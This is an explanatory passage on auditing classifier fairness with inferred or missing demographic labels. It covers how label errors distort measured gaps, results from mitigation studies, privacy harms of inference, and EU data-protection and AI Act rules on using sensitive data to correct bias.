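A developer who has no group labels for testing may try to infer them. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) describes a common setup with two datasets. One has texts and correct answers, and the other has texts and group labels. A classifier trained on the second dataset predicts the missing group labels in the first.

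Errors in the inferred labels usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose there are equal numbers of female and male surgeons, and an occupation classifier recognises 70 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men. The true gap is 0.10. Now suppose the inferred labels put 20 per cent of each group in the wrong group, regardless of whether the classifier recognises them. The people labelled as men are then 80 per cent men and 20 per cent women, and the reverse holds for those labelled as women:

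Rate for "men" = 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.78

Rate for "women" = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.72

The measured gap is 0.06. For any error rate e, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a developer who knows e can divide by 1 − 2e to recover the true gap. Estimating e requires true labels for at least some people.

Label errors shrink the measured gap more when the groups are unequal in size. Let a be the share of men among those labelled as men, and b the share of women among those labelled as women. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by a + b − 1. If 14.6 per cent of surgeons are women, as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, the same 20 per cent error rate means that most of the surgeons labelled as women are men. In that case a is about 0.96 and b is about 0.41, so a true gap of 0.10 is measured as about 0.04.

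These formulas assume that the labelling errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. If they are related, the measured gap can be too large or even have the wrong sign. Suppose the classifier recognises 70 of 100 female surgeons and 80 of 100 male surgeons, and the only labelling errors are 20 women labelled as men. If the classifier recognises all 20 of these women, the measured rates are 62.5% for women (50 of 80) and 83.3% for men (100 of 120), so the gap appears to be about 21 percentage points instead of 10. If it recognises none of them, the measured rates are 87.5% for women (70 of 80) and 66.7% for men (80 of 120), so the classifier appears to favour women.

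| The 20 mislabelled women | Measured rate for women | Measured rate for men | Measured gap in favour of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mislabelled | 70.0% | 80.0% | 0.10 |
| All recognised as surgeons | 62.5% | 83.3% | 0.21 |
| All missed | 87.5% | 66.7% | −0.21 |

The case in the second row is a realistic danger for text. A woman whose biography resembles those of male surgeons may be more likely both to be labelled "man" and to be recognised as a surgeon. Neplenbroek and colleagues found errors of this kind in chatbots' hidden states, where stereotypical interests sometimes overrode a stated identity.

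### Mitigation with wrong labels

Wrong labels also affect mitigation itself. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), a study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, tested six methods that normally require a label for each person. The researchers used records of 7,214 criminal defendants, labelled by race, and 30,000 credit card clients, labelled by gender. They flipped labels to simulate eleven levels of accuracy, from 0 to 100 per cent, and varied whether the errors fell more heavily on one group. They scored the results with the true labels.

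Their measure of fairness, the p%-rule, compares two groups by dividing the lower rate of favourable predictions by the higher. If a classifier approves 40 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the score is 0.8, a common minimum for calling a classifier non-discriminatory. Unlike the true positive rate gap, the p%-rule does not account for who deserved approval.

For the four methods that needed group labels only in training, more accurate labels produced fairer decisions, while labels below 50 per cent accuracy made the decisions less fair. At 75 per cent accuracy, all six methods still improved on an untreated classifier. Label errors most affected resampling, which changes how often each group appears in the training data, and threshold optimisation, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. They least affected the disparate impact remover, which makes the groups' input features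 more alike.

A third test involved predicting the party of 736 politicians from their tweets. Three existing models inferred the politicians' gender, and the best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on women and on men) of 76.5 per cent.

| Gender labels used for mitigation | Method with the best score | p%-rule |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | – | 0.52 |
| Inferred | Exponentiated gradient reduction | 0.733 |
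| True | Threshold optimisation | 0.939 |

Inferred labels gave about half the improvement that true labels did. This supports the weaker reading of the argument's conclusion but counts against the stronger one. The size of the difference is uncertain because the test set had only about 147 politicians. The p%-rule is also an odd measure for this task, since even a perfect classifier would score below 1 if women and men belonged to the parties in different proportions.

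The researchers advise using inferred labels only when they are at least 75 per cent accurate. A developer needs some true labels to check this. The gender networks that Leteno and colleagues trained on artificial descriptions were 98.4 per cent accurate on full biographies, while AMSAL's dialect assignments were only 55 to 59 per cent accurate.

The researchers also conclude that mitigation always improves fairness when the accuracy is reasonable, even if the errors are biased. Their simulations don't support a claim that broad. The simulations varied which group the errors fell on but chose the affected people within each group at random, so the errors were unrelated to the outcome.

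### Limits on the gap without anyone's label

Group shares can narrow down a gap without assigning anyone to a group. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) works out every combination of groups and outcomes that is consistent with separate, incomplete datasets. Suppose a classifier recognises 75 of 100 surgeons, half of them women. Those totals alone allow any gap from 0.5 in favour of men to 0.5 in favour of women. Now suppose the developer also knows the shares in two regions:

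| Region | Women | Men | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| South | 5 | 45 | 30 |

At most five of the people recognised in the North can be men, so at least 40 are women. Across both regions, the classifier therefore recognises 40 to 50 of the 50 women and 25 to 35 of the 50 men. The recognition rate is between 0.1 and 0.5 higher for women, so the developer knows the direction of the gap without a record of anyone's gender.

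This check uses group-level knowledge to measure bias, not to reduce it, and does not use the embeddings. The range it gives is wide, though, and would be wider if women and men were spread evenly across the regions. Checking a two-point improvement this way would require regions, or other subdivisions, in which nearly everyone belongs to the same group.

### Which groups get named

A check covers only the groups someone chose to compare. The main experiments on BLIND and DAFair used two genders and two dialects, and both papers list this as a limitation. Iskander and colleagues acknowledge that dialect may be an inaccurate proxy for race, and Orgad and Belinkov call their view of racial bias US-centric. A smaller gap between the dialects does not show that a system is fair to Black authors who write standard English, since they count as white in this data.

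Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) criticise fairness research for collapsing gender, race, ethnicity and sexuality into single categories with little attention to what the data records. A race label may record how people describe themselves or how others see them. Someone studying discrimination by employers may need the second kind, but a description such as "a black writer" does not show which kind it is. Tonneau and colleagues found that using different signals of the same group can even reverse the direction of a measured bias.

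Testing race and gender separately can also miss a problem where they intersect. Suppose four groups are the same size, and a classifier recognises 60 per cent of Black women and white men but 80 per cent of Black men and white women. The rate is 70 per cent for women, men, Black people and white people, so the race and gender gaps are both zero.

Tomar found that in 69.9 per cent of apparent improvements, mitigation narrowed the gap for race or sex but made results worse at their intersection. But the same pattern appeared in 55.0 per cent of improvements when two untreated classifiers differed only in their random seed. Without threshold optimisation, the figure for mitigation fell to 46.9 per cent. Threshold optimisation mostly made the classifier worse for everyone, and reporting only the smaller gap would hide the 13.3-point drop in accuracy both overall and in the worst-served subgroup.

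DAFair can handle more than two groups if the developer writes descriptions for each. Covering every combination of two genders and four racial groups would take eight sets of descriptions, and any group missing from the list would have no penalty of its own. BLIND does not require a list, and Orgad and Belinkov suggest that it may reduce biases nobody has identified. They also point out that such biases cannot be measured without annotations.

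CDT (2024), a US digital rights organisation, lists several ways to measure disparities, including "cohort discovery", which uses pattern detection to find groups in the data. A developer could, for instance, cluster the biographies and compare the clusters' true positive rates, which requires only the occupation labels. A cluster with a low rate might be a demographic group or just a collection of very short biographies, so someone would still have to read the texts to find out.

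### Inference as a privacy harm

Inferring someone's ethnicity or religion can harm them even if the purpose is fairness. They may have chosen not to disclose it, and a leaked label could expose them to discrimination. A wrong label carries the same risk and also assigns them an identity that isn't theirs. The practice is still common. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* names Meta and Twitter as companies that have used models to predict missing attributes.

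Developers can balance representations without storing any person's inferred group. DAFair can discard its comparison of a biography with the descriptions once it has calculated the penalty, and the finished classifier does not need to repeat the comparison. This avoids creating a database of sensitive labels that someone could steal or reuse. The comparison is still a kind of inference, since similarity shares of 0.731 and 0.269 amount to a guess about gender, even if they are then discarded. This approach also covers only training, and testing the classifier still requires either labels or another way of estimating the gap.

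The idea behind weak proxies is that deliberately inaccurate group labels could protect people during testing. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, nobody can conclude much from any one of them. If the two groups are the same size and the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the developer can still estimate the true gap between the groups by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2. But this also multiplies the random error by five, so matching the precision of true labels requires about 25 times as many people.

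### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These categories, listed in the annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. Gender labels as such are therefore subject only to ordinary data protection rules. The strictest rules cover some of the attributes, such as race, for which the evidence that mitigation works without labels is weakest.

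Inferring the attribute does not avoid these restrictions. *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) argues that a surname or postcode can count as sensitive data when someone uses it to infer ethnicity, because the EU's Court of Justice treats information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait as sensitive data. The inferred label counts as sensitive even if it is wrong.

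Some legal scholars would narrow this to cases where the inference is easy and reliable. Papageorgiou cites Ashurst and Weller's survey *Fairness Without Demographic Data* (2023), among others, for the view that proxy models are now fairly simple and cheap to use. Their reliability is more doubtful because their accuracy often differs between groups. On this narrower reading, better proxies would face stricter rules. Papageorgiou also notes that the analysis may differ for methods that use a proxy only as a rough signal of unfairness, without inferring the trait. DAFair might be one of these methods because it is designed to make texts equally similar to each description, but it still measures those similarities for each text.

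The AI Act originally made an exception in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since July 2026, moved this exception to a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For them, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The exception does not oblige them to look for bias.

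The main conditions remain strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose.
- The organisation must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation and strict access controls, and must not pass it to other parties.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It must record why it needed the data.

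The European Commission proposed a looser standard of necessity, but the Council and Parliament restored "strict necessity", according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EDRi, a digital rights network, still objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the reform weakens or complicates the safeguards on special category data. The conditions carried over from the old article, so the main change is that many more organisations can now use the exception.

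The first condition could make it harder for a developer to justify using real labels for training. If artificial descriptions reduce bias about as well as real labels do, as they did for gender in full biographies, it is hard to argue that the real labels are strictly necessary. Real labels are easier to justify for testing, because artificial texts cannot show how a classifier treats the people it assesses.

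Orgad and colleagues found that unfairness can return when someone retrains a classifier's top layer. A company that deleted its group labels after correcting the bias would have to collect new ones to check the retrained version.
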